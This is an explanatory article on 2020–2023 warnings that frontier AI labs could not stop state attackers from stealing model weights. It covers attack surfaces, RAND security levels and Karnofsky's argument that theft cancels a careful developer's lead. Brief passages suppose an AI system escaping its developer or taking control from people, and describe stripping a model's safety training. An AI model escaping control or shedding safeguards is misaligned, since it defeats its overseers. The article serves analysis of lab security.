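# Warnings from the AI safety community about security at frontier AI labs, 2020 to 2023

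## Model weights, state attackers and the first warnings

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often called AI labs or frontier developers, spend very large sums training the most capable AI models. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Between 2020 and 2023, a loose community of researchers, funders and forum writers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI warned that these companies could not keep the weights from a determined state attacker, meaning a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one. They also argued that weight theft, the copying of weights from a developer's systems without permission, could undo the developer's precautions. Others in and around the community thought the danger was overstated or the priority was wrong. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed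 public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### What weights are and where they sit

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that turns input into output, and the numbers those calculations use. The numbers start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, compare its guess at each next fragment with the real one, and adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the numbers hold what the model has learned.

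RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At that rate, the GPT-4 training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs some skill in machine learning and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Training costs have kept rising, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts them at hundreds of millions of dollars for frontier models.

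A lab also cannot monitor how people use a stolen copy on someone else's machines or cut them off, as it can with its own customers. Refusals that the developer trained into the model offer little protection either. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Meta had released that model's weights for anyone to download, but the same method would work on stolen weights.

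Models date quickly. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that how much this matters to a thief depends on the thief's aim. Nevo granted that the arrival of a better model matters to a country trying to keep pace economically, though a theft might still be worth years of progress. It hardly matters to someone who wants to use a model to do mass harm, if the stolen model is good enough for that purpose.

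Besides weights, a model's abilities and a lab's research ideas are worth stealing. Distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs, copies some of its abilities without touching the weights. Engineers can remember research ideas and take them elsewhere, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Weights are easier to defend because they are a single, large digital object. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, a size that makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot, and observed that few people who work with a model need to be able to read out the whole file. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, once told its podcast audience that a model costing up to hundreds of millions of dollars might fill only a few gigabytes and run on a laptop, but that description fits small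 models.

Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, but model weights are harder to control once the model is serving customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, describes copies of a model spread over rented chips and shared data centres, unchanged through millions of requests. Backups in cloud storage add further copies, and RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes targeting a less secure copy. Companies mostly can't protect the weights by disconnecting the machines from the internet, because customers expect answers at any hour.

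The attack surface, meaning all the hardware, software and people through which an attacker could get in, is wider still. Ladish's list includes developers' laptops, email and chat, the systems that gather training data, the code repository, the customer interfaces, and the outside software that all of these depend on. When attackers get in through that outside software, or through a supplier of hardware or services, it is called a supply-chain attack, and when they trick an employee into giving them access, it is called social engineering.

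An insider is someone with legitimate access who deliberately steals, leaks or sabotages, and Nevo illustrated the risk with a calculation. Suppose the head of a lab is 98% sure of each of 50 employees and lets all of them read the weights. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a chance of about 64% that at least one does. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the calculation treats a vague 2% doubt about a colleague as a real 2% chance of a leak and assumes that each person decides independently. It still supports keeping the access list short, since with 10 people the chance of a leak falls to about 18%.

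### Criminals, insiders and states

Information security protects information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, change or destruction. How much a lab needs depends on who is attacking. RAND graded attacking operations by capacity, and the table lists the grades as Nevo described them to Rodriguez and Harris. Insiders have their own row, although RAND graded them with criminal syndicates because many of the same defences work against both.

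| Attacker | People and time | Budget per operation | Typical aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Money or amusement |
| Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Money or amusement |
| Criminal syndicates | Dozens of people | Up to $1 million | Ransom, theft of intellectual property |
| Insiders | Often one person, already inside | Small | Money or ideology, sometimes under extortion |
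| States, standard operations | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million | Commercial secrets, sabotage of infrastructure |
| States, top-priority operations | Thousands of people | Up to about $1 billion | The few things a leading power wants most |

Besides having more money, a state can break the law with impunity, tap the cables that carry internet traffic, recruit or place people inside a company, and send someone to break into its offices. Nevo estimated that most countries can manage nothing beyond a standard state operation, while the strongest could run a hundred of these a year.

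States also hold more zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Companies plan for these by layering defences. If each of three layers independently stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand gets through. A gang with a single zero-day breaks one layer and still faces the other two. An agency with 50 or 100, covering most of the products a lab uses, may be able to break all three, in which case the one-in-a-thousand estimate no longer holds. Nevo pointed to a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report flaws to the government, which by Nevo's account passes them to its own hackers. The price of a zero-day is also a poor guide to how safe a lab is. One for a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND observes that a state with a stock of such tools pays far less for each additional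 use.

Ordinary commercial security developed to stop the criminals at the top of the table. They carry out tens of thousands of attacks every year, so defenders know their methods well, and capable companies usually catch them. Most of these attackers want money and will choose another target if the first is too difficult to rob, but a state that wants a particular lab's model has much less reason to look elsewhere.

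Companies also face no market pressure to close the gap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hacked company may suffer no consequences if the public never finds out, while its users and national security are harmed. Strong security hampers the company immediately, because every employee who loses access to the weights finds it harder to contribute. Public commitments still reflect these incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

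It is harder to say how far a lab's security falls short against states. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted thought that standard industry practice would hold off even the best state operations, while others thought that no physically possible defense would. Nevo thought that known breaches refuted the first view and that the second was somewhat overstated, since states have tried and failed to obtain some secrets. Much of the later argument was over positions between these two views.

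### The community and what it wrote in 2020 and 2021

Much of the argument appeared on two websites. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong began as a site about clear reasoning and became a main venue for debate about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the research. It gave about $2.5 million in a single two-year grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how institutions should handle AI.

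These circles overlapped with the labs. Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. According to Ladish, Anthropic's entire security team in 2022 was Ladish and Ben Mann, both working part-time. That same year, Ladish and Lennart Heim of GovAI wrote a forum essay on AI and information security. Some of the people who gave warnings had seen a lab's defences from the inside, which makes their warnings more credible. But they read one another's work and often had the same funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people would be.

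Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) had already raised concern about lab security, urging people worried about global catastrophes to consider careers in the field. The next two years added little. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written by Luke Muehlhauser between November 2020 and January 2021, is the clearest statement of a funder's priorities. It says that Open Philanthropy could identify few intermediate goals that would clearly help, because a well-meant policy could easily do harm. Its exceptions include work on "high assurance" in advanced AI systems (well-founded confidence that a system will behave as intended) and wider awareness of how hard such confidence is to get.

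That passage does not mention theft or security, and no grant in the accompanying list gives protecting AI labs as its purpose. The essay opens with an American programme of the 1990s that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the programme is only an example of governance having a large effect, and is not meant to liken AI to loose warheads. But by 2021 the stated goal covered security as well as safety, and Muehlhauser listed possible defences for a developer in another footnote, including secure hardware for model weights, background checks and a procedure for deciding when to ask the government for help.

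*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 post supported by a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative fellowship, discussed spying more fully and drew lessons from the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the project's workers, but they passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and may have sped up the Soviet bomb program by two or three years. Most acted out of ideology. The post expected money to matter more in AI, where the work happens in private companies and a person caught spying risks less than a wartime traitor did. It also named nationalism and a belief in open-source software as likely motives. It concluded that espionage would, on balance, make catastrophe more likely, chiefly by reducing the leader's advantage and worsening relations between rivals.

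The post also argued that spying would matter less if the scaling hypothesis were true. Existing methods would then yield transformative AI once developers made the models big enough, so there would be few decisive ideas to steal. That is reasonable for ideas and know-how, which were the post's subject, but scaling increases the incentive to steal weights. The more of a model's value comes from the computing power spent on it, the more a thief saves by taking the finished model.

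It also warned that secrecy could make dangerous systems harder to understand, and that strict vetting might drive good researchers from careful labs to careless ones. A commenter on LessWrong went further and denied that the case for preventing espionage had been made. Without spies, the commenter argued, no side would know who was ahead, and each might assume the worst and cut its spending on safety.

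Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, was blunter in an online chat in early September 2021, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He expected intelligence services to steal the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If 150 employees knew a company's ideas and every system administrator could reach its code and models, he thought, someone would reveal the ideas over a beer, and people of doubtful loyalty would copy the rest once a crisis began. He wanted labs to share sensitive work internally only with those who needed it. One participant asked whether information security was a major bottleneck. Yudkowsky saw the obstacle as technical, because nobody knew how to make such a system safe. He thought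 keeping thieves out would at best give researchers time to find out.

The record for these two years is thin, with only a funder's footnote, a history post and part of a chat. The further reading on the EA Forum's *Information security* page also has nothing between 2019 and Ladish and Heim's essay of May 2022. That list may be incomplete, and people inside the labs may have said more in private, but most of the public argument dates from 2022 and 2023.

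### Timeline, 2020 to 2023

- **May 2020:** Open Philanthropy funds GovAI's research on AI governance.
- **November 2020 to January 2021:** Open Philanthropy names high assurance in AI systems as a goal of its grantmaking.
- **2021:** *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws lessons for AI from the Manhattan Project.
- **September 2021:** Yudkowsky predicts that intelligence services will steal AGI code.
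- **2 May 2022:** Ladish and Heim publish their essay on information security and AI.
- **March 2023:** The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leak online.
- **April 2023:** 80,000 Hours adds information security to its list of priority career paths.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes a scaling policy, which ties safeguards, security included, to its models' capabilities.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
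- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes a trial version of its own scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework.
- **2023, month aside:** RAND releases the interim version of its study on securing model weights.

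## The case for extraordinary security at AI labs

The first full public argument that AI labs must prepare for state attackers appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) built on Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 appeal for people to enter the field and tried to explain why the work mattered so much. Jeffrey Ladish was on Anthropic's security team and had earlier led security for a cryptocurrency company, and Lennart Heim worked on AI hardware and governance at GovAI. Both wrote in a personal capacity. They thanked Ben Mann, the only other member of Anthropic's security team; Luke Muehlhauser, the funder's main writer about governance; Markus Anderljung; and Leah McCuan for feedback.

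They concluded that any safe path to AGI would take an "extraordinary" information security effort, and that labs should begin it at once. They reasoned that AGI would have great strategic value, and that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe with it, up to human extinction. Governments would come to see its value and send their hackers after the organisations closest to building it. Those organisations have a huge attack surface, and most attempts to secure systems of such complexity have failed, even when the stakes were large, as in the Manhattan Project. The labs' current measures were not good enough to do better, and security is hard to add to a finished system.

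Ladish and Heim considered defence against ordinary cybercriminals difficult, but not extraordinarily so. Only state attackers would require more security than a well-run technology company might have anyway, so the case for extraordinary security depends heavily on whether states would attack AI labs.

### Why states would target a lab

One of the three reasons Ladish and Heim gave to expect them was military advantage. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and others were already acting as if AI could improve drones, submarine detection, missile detection and hacking tools. Language models might also help with propaganda, and code-writing models such as OpenAI's Codex and DeepMind's AlphaCode might help with hacking.

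Money was another motive for stealing from AI labs. AI companies had raised $216.6 billion, including at least a couple of billion for companies expressly pursuing AGI, and states also steal commercial secrets. Industrial espionage is especially attractive when the victim cannot easily detect the theft or enforce its rights.

The idea of AGI as a strategic technology was already circulating, and this worried them most. Armies and intelligence agencies could read the same arguments that had persuaded the effective altruism community, including a chapter on strategy in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A government might fear that a rival would build AGI first, as happened with early nuclear weapons.

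Whether a state tries to steal a model depends on how decisive the state believes the model is, even if that belief is wrong. Ladish and Heim conceded that spies might ignore AGI labs while governments thought AGI too remote to matter. They expected that to change as the labs' products became useful for things states already cared about.

The military and commercial reasons were better supported in 2022, but they mostly justify what RAND would later class as a standard state operation. A state would spend anything like $1 billion on robbing one company only if it thought AGI supremely important. Ladish and Heim had only indirect evidence that states believed this, since the fact that officials could read Bostrom does not show that they had read him or agreed. The essay also does not discuss whether people who publicly explain AGI's strategic value add to the danger, as they would if perception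 makes a lab a target.

Ladish and Heim also listed targets outside the labs. They included the vendors of a lab's computing infrastructure and software because of the risk of supply-chain attacks. A supplier's own designs are also worth stealing, particularly for a country that export bans prevent from buying the finished product. Ladish and Heim thought that AI governance researchers, of whom Heim was one, might attract spies too if they seemed to know something strategic about systems under development. A lab can do little about either weakness because it does not run its suppliers' networks or a think tank's email.

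### The attack surface of a model like GPT-3

Ladish and Heim used a project like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to show what a lab would have to defend. The paper that announced GPT-3 had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and some access to the models. The code usually runs on cloud machines, separate systems collect and clean the training data, others train and test the model, and an interface gives people outside the company limited access.

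Each of these parts contains a lot of software that the lab did not write. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, alone has more than 20 million lines of code. A browser plug-in on a developer's laptop might steal source code, and an antivirus program might send confidential files elsewhere. The cloud provider's systems might have a flaw, or the lab might set them up wrongly. In a reply to Ladish and Heim on LessWrong, a reader who had worked at two large technology companies added machine-learning tools to this list. Researchers assemble these tools from public repositories that hardly anyone polices, and a common programming notebook accepts commands from the open internet by default.

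Ladish and Heim thought people were generally the weakest part of security. An attacker can trick a developer into typing a password on a fake page, take over someone's phone number to receive their login codes, or talk a help desk into resetting an account. Attackers can also use cheap physical tools. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

### Twenty routes at 5% each

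A large attack surface matters because the attacker needs only one route to work. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a lab has 20 independent routes in, and an attacker has a 5% chance of success on each. All 20 fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. (Nevo's 50 employees also gave 64%. In both cases the number of chances multiplied by the size of each comes to one, and with many small chances the answer is then always close to 63%.)

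To bring the overall risk down to 5%, the defenders would have to reduce the chance on every route roughly twentyfold, to about 0.26%. This helps explain why good ordinary practice might not be enough.

But the 64% depends on the routes being independent. With a 5% chance per route, the attacker's overall chance could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It would be 5% if all 20 routes worked or failed together, perhaps because each ends at the same login system, and 100% if exactly one route always worked and nobody knew which.

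Real attack routes overlap. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on configuring computer networks to resist attack, notes that attack paths often share steps, and that modellers often assume independence because the alternative is significantly harder to calculate. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) similarly criticizes most of the measures it reviews. Uncertainty about the attacker also makes the chances of success on different routes correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that a state has the tools to threaten the lab, and that each route has a 10% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The average is still 5% per route, but the chance of a break-in falls to 44%.

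Other simplifications make the figure too low. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) lists its model's assumptions: exploiting one flaw does not change the chance of exploiting similar ones, attackers do not improve, they all have the same skills, and there are no zero-days, social engineering or insiders. A serious state operation would violate most of these assumptions. An attacker who has read an employee's email, for example, is more likely to guess what will fool that employee's colleagues, and can try again later if the first attempt fails.

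An intruder who gets in must still get the weights out. When RAND asked experts how feasible each method of attack was, it counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. If the intruder in the example still has an even chance of failing on the way out, the 64% becomes 32%. Labs can do a lot to make that last step harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, proposes a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights, meant to work even if the other defences have failed.

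The number of ways into a lab's systems is a poor guide to the risk of weight theft, because terabytes of data have to leave through a few channels that the lab can restrict. It is a better guide to the risk of source code theft, because source code is small enough to leave through almost any channel.

### Nova DasSarma on the state of the art

Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, who both built and secured the company's computer systems, had come to a similar view. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2022, which 80,000 Hours published that June, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop a really advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data. DasSarma thought that was "kind of right".

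Her example was an attack on iPhones that required no action from the owner. The attackers found a flaw in how the phone decompressed a certain kind of image and used it to build a working computer inside the decompression software. That computer then delivered the rest of the attack. The available defences were essentially to block almost all of a phone's connections or to go without phones.

Even so, she thought social engineering works most often. Someone pleasant befriends an employee at a party, later gets into the building as a guest, and plugs a USB stick into a machine. The employee could be a member of the operations staff or a guard who uses the company wifi, and such people may be easier to fool than those with the most access.

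"If we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen," DasSarma said, but she thought that with more time a lab could build systems on formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to have no unexpected behaviour. In 2022 such proofs existed only for fairly small programs. Wiblin brought up some of the internet's master encryption keys, which he understood to be in an underground vault that takes six of nine keyholders to open. As far as either of them knew, the keys had never been stolen. DasSarma pointed out that the keys are very small, and Wiblin added that their guardians rarely need them. An AI model that serves customers is much larger and in constant use.

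She also described the shielded and guarded rooms in which the American military develops secret software. Developers can't bring in outside devices, so they need internal copies of the documentation and code libraries that other programmers get from the internet. A patient attacker may still have planted malicious code in those copies. She thought a company serving customers online could adopt only limited versions of these measures.

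Earlier in the interview, Wiblin had asked whether labs should just not train models whose leak would be disastrous. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing such models was one reason not to train them, but expected people to build them anyway. Ladish and Heim argued from much the same premises but did not consider the option of not training such models. A lab that can't protect a dangerous model can either spend more on security or not build it. Extraordinary security is the better choice only if somebody will build the model regardless, or if its benefits are worth the risk.

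The interview is weak independent confirmation because DasSarma and Ladish worked for the same small company. DasSarma also could not think of any stolen machine-learning models, though she added that a victim might have kept a theft quiet.

### What Ladish and Heim asked for

They recommended starting with easy improvements: up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption, and strong multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Staff training and background checks would come next. They wrote that robust security would also need investment and "difficult tradeoffs", which they did not name. They thought organisations important to the development of AGI should be about as secure as national governments.

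They also asked people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to learn what security engineers call the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail rather than how to make it work. A researcher has not learned this habit if they worry that a code-writing model might be dangerous but stop worrying once they put it in a Docker container, a common way to separate a program from the rest of a machine.

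The concrete recommendations would have helped mainly against less capable attackers than those the essay was about. RAND later defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Multi-factor login, regular software updates and basic staff training belong to SL1. Stricter versions belong to SL2, which should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. But Ladish and Heim called the basic controls only a first step, and said they wanted to help organisations that were just starting to think about security.

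The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives a better idea of what extraordinary effort might involve. The lab would develop its most important models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay on shielded racks inside single-site enclosures, where only code that the lab had tested and signed could run. The lab would vet and monitor staff in five tiers, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone. But the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its people well enough.

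In 2022 there was no such picture, and the essay set no budget, deadline or test for when security would be good enough. Nor did it say who should pay or what governments should do. Ladish returned to some of these gaps two years later in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but admitted that this was not a well-calibrated estimate.

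The essay was also vague about what labs should protect. It mentioned AGI systems, organisations and strategically relevant information, but the best defence depends on which of these a thief wants. Research ideas are harder to guard than weights. RAND's 2026 study of how to protect such ideas lists 44 methods of attack and recommends dividing knowledge so that few employees have all of it. The ideas are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

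By 2024 Ladish had come to think that source code probably mattered more than weights for the risk of catastrophe. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that a thief with the weights can run the model, but a thief who also knows how to train it can make a stronger one and skip the precautions. He thought source code was also much harder to protect. If he was right, the limits on outgoing data that make weights easier to defend do little to protect source code, which matters more.

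### How much depends on each premise

Ladish and Heim say that states act on what they believe about AGI, so its real strategic value affects the harm from a theft more than the likelihood of one. If AGI never came, states might still steal from the labs, but the losses would be the kind that defence and technology companies already suffer. It would then be hard to justify spending far more on security than those companies do.

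The case for extraordinary security depends almost entirely on states treating the labs as high-priority targets. In 2022 this was a forecast, which people who work on the problem have since come to share. *AI Security Priorities* consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage first in importance. Their ranking is evidence of what defenders fear, but it doesn't show what any government has decided to do. Several of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs.

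The size of the attack surface is the least disputed premise, and the conclusion would hold even if the surface were smaller. In the example, cutting the number of routes from 20 to 10 still leaves a 40% chance of a break-in.

The claim that most attempts at securing such systems have failed is harder to rely on, because it can also be used to argue against extraordinary security. If states break into everything regardless of effort, extraordinary effort is a waste of money, as some readers quickly suggested. The claim supports extraordinary security only if failure has been common but avoidable. Ladish and Heim supported the claim with a handful of well-known breaches, which cannot establish a failure rate because nobody lists the systems that withstood attack. Many breaches are also missing from the public record. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast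 majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than the examples suggest.

The essay does not describe any lab's defences, so readers in 2022 had to take Ladish's word that they were insufficient. He was probably right, since he and Mann were protecting Anthropic part-time. By April 2024 the team had grown to 30, and Ladish told AXRP that the leading companies were still between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's own policy also supports his view. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's ASL-3 security standard covers attackers including criminals, employees and untargeted state campaigns, but leaves protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" to a higher standard that Anthropic expected to need later.

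Even people inside a lab struggle to tell whether its security is sufficient. Ladish recalled putting controls in place at a lab and having no way to tell whether they worked. Engineers can measure how often a service fails, but a security team that sees no intruder may have kept attackers out, missed a skilled one, or never faced a serious attack.

Ladish and Heim also assumed that anyone who steals from a careful lab will be less careful than the lab. Without that assumption, theft changes who has AGI but not how dangerous it is. One LessWrong reader questioned the priority given to security for a different reason, arguing that little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage.

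The essay's advice to start early has held up best. RAND thought the measures needed for SL5, the level of security meant to stop the most capable attackers, might take five years to develop and deploy. Thiergart and colleagues devote the whole first version of their standard to measures that labs must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and chips with the right protections built in. They hope this will enable labs to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This supports starting early on buildings, chips and vetting, but a lab can tighten its login security in weeks. The urgency in 2022 also depended on when AGI would arrive, and the essay gave no date. On RAND's estimate, a lab that expected AGI in 2027 had to start immediately, while one that expected it in 2050 could have waited.

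## The argument that theft would cancel a careful developer's lead

Ladish and Heim assumed that whoever stole a model would handle it less carefully than the lab that built it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in several essays from 2022 and early 2023 that making a very powerful AI system safe would take extra months of work, and that a careful developer could take that time only while nobody less careful had a comparable system. Someone who copied the weights would have one immediately, so the careful developer would lose those months.

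### Magma and its rule about information

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky imagined an AI company called Magma in a world much like the present one. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning systems that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology. It also expects to have six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar.

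Magma has to weigh two dangers. If it deploys its system too early, the system may have unintended goals and take control away from people, which Karnofsky called action risk. If Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy a system with the same flaw, which he called inaction risk. While Magma is ahead, it can work on reducing action risk without running into inaction risk. Once it has a system that is both powerful and reliably safe, it needs some of its lead left to use that system to patch security holes, watch for dangerous AI elsewhere and do more safety research before less careful developers catch up.

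In this plan, security is meant to keep hackers from getting the weights or information about how Magma trained them, and to keep Magma's own unproven systems from escaping.

Karnofsky also wanted Magma to share information selectively, and in *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022) he sorted information by who should have it. In his view, developers should spread methods for making AI safer as widely as possible, since even a careless lab might use them. They should be choosier about who sees demonstrations of a new system's power, because these could spur rivals to race harder. They should share with nobody the code that would let an outsider deploy a dangerous system. He admitted that the categories blur, because the same finding may help people both build a system and make it safe, and he left open how Magma would decide who counts as careful. However Magma settles these questions,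 theft defeats the scheme, because the thief takes the code that Magma would have shared with nobody.

The essay's title compares AI development to a race across a minefield. Each runner wants to lead, but running too fast may set off a mine that endangers everyone. Karnofsky hoped that careful developers would together always be strong enough to contain careless ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. He thought stealing the weights could be "tantamount to stealing the AI system", so a theft would suddenly shift the balance of power between the two groups.

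Karnofsky's argument also bears on the alternative Wiblin had raised with DasSarma, not training models that a lab can't protect. Karnofsky expected that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would end up with the most powerful systems. When Wiblin raised the same alternative with him in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he answered that it would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever.

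The third essay, *What AI companies can do today to help* (February 2023), turned the argument into advice for companies. It listed strong security as one of four things that would help, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and successful but careful AI projects. Karnofsky wrote that secure enough systems "could easily take years" to build. He wanted companies to hire some people for everyday protection and others to try out more exotic arrangements that the companies might need later. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, which left little time to delay the work. Karnofsky disclosed in a footnote that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

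### What a business has reason to pay for

Karnofsky did not expect companies to build this kind of security for business reasons alone. He wrote that a commercial project usually needs reasonable protection against hackers but doesn't necessarily need to withstand a well-resourced state that wants its intellectual property. Brundage's point about incentives applies here, since much of the harm from a quiet theft falls on people outside the company.

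The company's own loss may also be smaller than the cost of training suggests. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written blog post on attackers' possible motives, Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to the stolen model, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased, OpenAI could release its best model and undercut the thief. On this view, a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to spend heavily on protecting its weights from a state.

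A developer would have a better reason to protect its research methods. RAND warns that the spread of such methods could wipe out competitive advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. Commercial incentives may therefore lead developers to adopt some of the security Karnofsky wanted, but they would protect trade secrets first.

### A 12-month lead and a thief who needs one month

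The numbers in this example are invented. A careful developer finishes training a powerful model 12 months before a careless rival could build its equal, and plans nine months of safety work before deploying it. Without a theft, the developer finishes that work with three months to spare, which it can use to set up defences. If the rival steals the weights on the day training finishes and needs one month to deploy them, its careless version will be in use eight months before the developer's safety work is done.

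In general, let L be the lead, S the time the safety work takes, t the time of the theft and d the time the thief needs to deploy, all in months. The careless rival deploys at L or at t + d, whichever comes first. The careful developer has min(L, t + d) − S months to spare, and a negative result means the rival deploys before the safety work is finished. In the table, S is always nine and d is always one.

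| Lead | Theft | Careless rival deploys | Safety work at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | Month 12 | Done, 3 months to spare |
| 12 months | First day | Month 1 | 8 months short |
| 12 months | After 4 months | Month 5 | 4 months short |
| 12 months | After 8 months | Month 9 | Just done |
| 7 months | None | Month 7 | 2 months short |
| 7 months | First day | Month 1 | 8 months short |
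| 4 months | None | Month 4 | 5 months short |
| 4 months | First day | Month 1 | 8 months short |

With a 12-month lead, each month that security delays the theft gives the developer back a month of safety time, until month 11, when the thief would do no better than by building the model itself. Security can therefore be worth having even if a state will eventually get through it. Karnofsky made this point when Wiblin suggested in their interview that an enormous effort might only raise the cost of a theft to $1 billion, which a state could easily pay. He replied that a difficult operation can also go wrong, perhaps several times, and that a few months could matter a great deal with very powerful systems. "By the time they steal it, you could have a better system," he said. He added that the risk of getting caught also makes a difference, particularly if governments come to punish such thefts.

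The arithmetic leaves out how the victim might react. If Magma learned of a theft, it might cut its own safety work short before the thief had deployed anything. Karnofsky thought it imaginable that a careful developer should take a real risk of deploying a catastrophically flawed system rather than stand by while others deployed theirs, though only as a last resort. On the other hand, the example treats the safety work as worthless until the ninth month, though in practice the first few months might remove much of the danger.

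The shorter leads in the table are closer to what developers have had. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Nine months of safety work would not fit within either average lead, even without a theft. An immediate theft would shorten a seven-month lead by six months and a four-month lead by three, compared with 11 months in the original example.

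This weakens the argument as a description of 2026 but doesn't refute it. Karnofsky assumed that Magma led by at least six months, and theft does the most damage to a developer that is far ahead. If a developer is only four months ahead, it has little time mainly because its lead is short, not because its model might be stolen. However, a lab whose in-house model is much better than the one it sells may have a longer lead than these averages suggest.

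Careful developers also share the lead as a group, so one of them can lose it for all the others. Karnofsky came to stress this in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He imagined ten companies with similarly capable models and saw little safety benefit in one or even three of them having perfect protection against weight theft, because a state that couldn't steal from one company would steal from another. Almost all of the benefit would come when the last company was secure. In 2022 he had written about a single company with a clear lead, and such a company's own security could decide the outcome.

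### Whether a thief could use the copy

The one month in the example assumes that the thief has enough chips and skilled people to use the stolen model. How many it needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants help designing a weapon may need only a few copies running at once. Speeding up a whole country's science, which is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind, would take many more. A thief with a twentieth of the developer's computing power could run about a twentieth as many copies, so research that would take the developer's machines one month would take the thief's about 20.

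Thieves without enough chips to use a stolen model at scale might find it hard to rent more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for model output is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it. That would hinder a small state or a criminal gang much more than a government that already has large data centres. Most thieves with enough chips are already in the AI race, and the argument is about these competitors.

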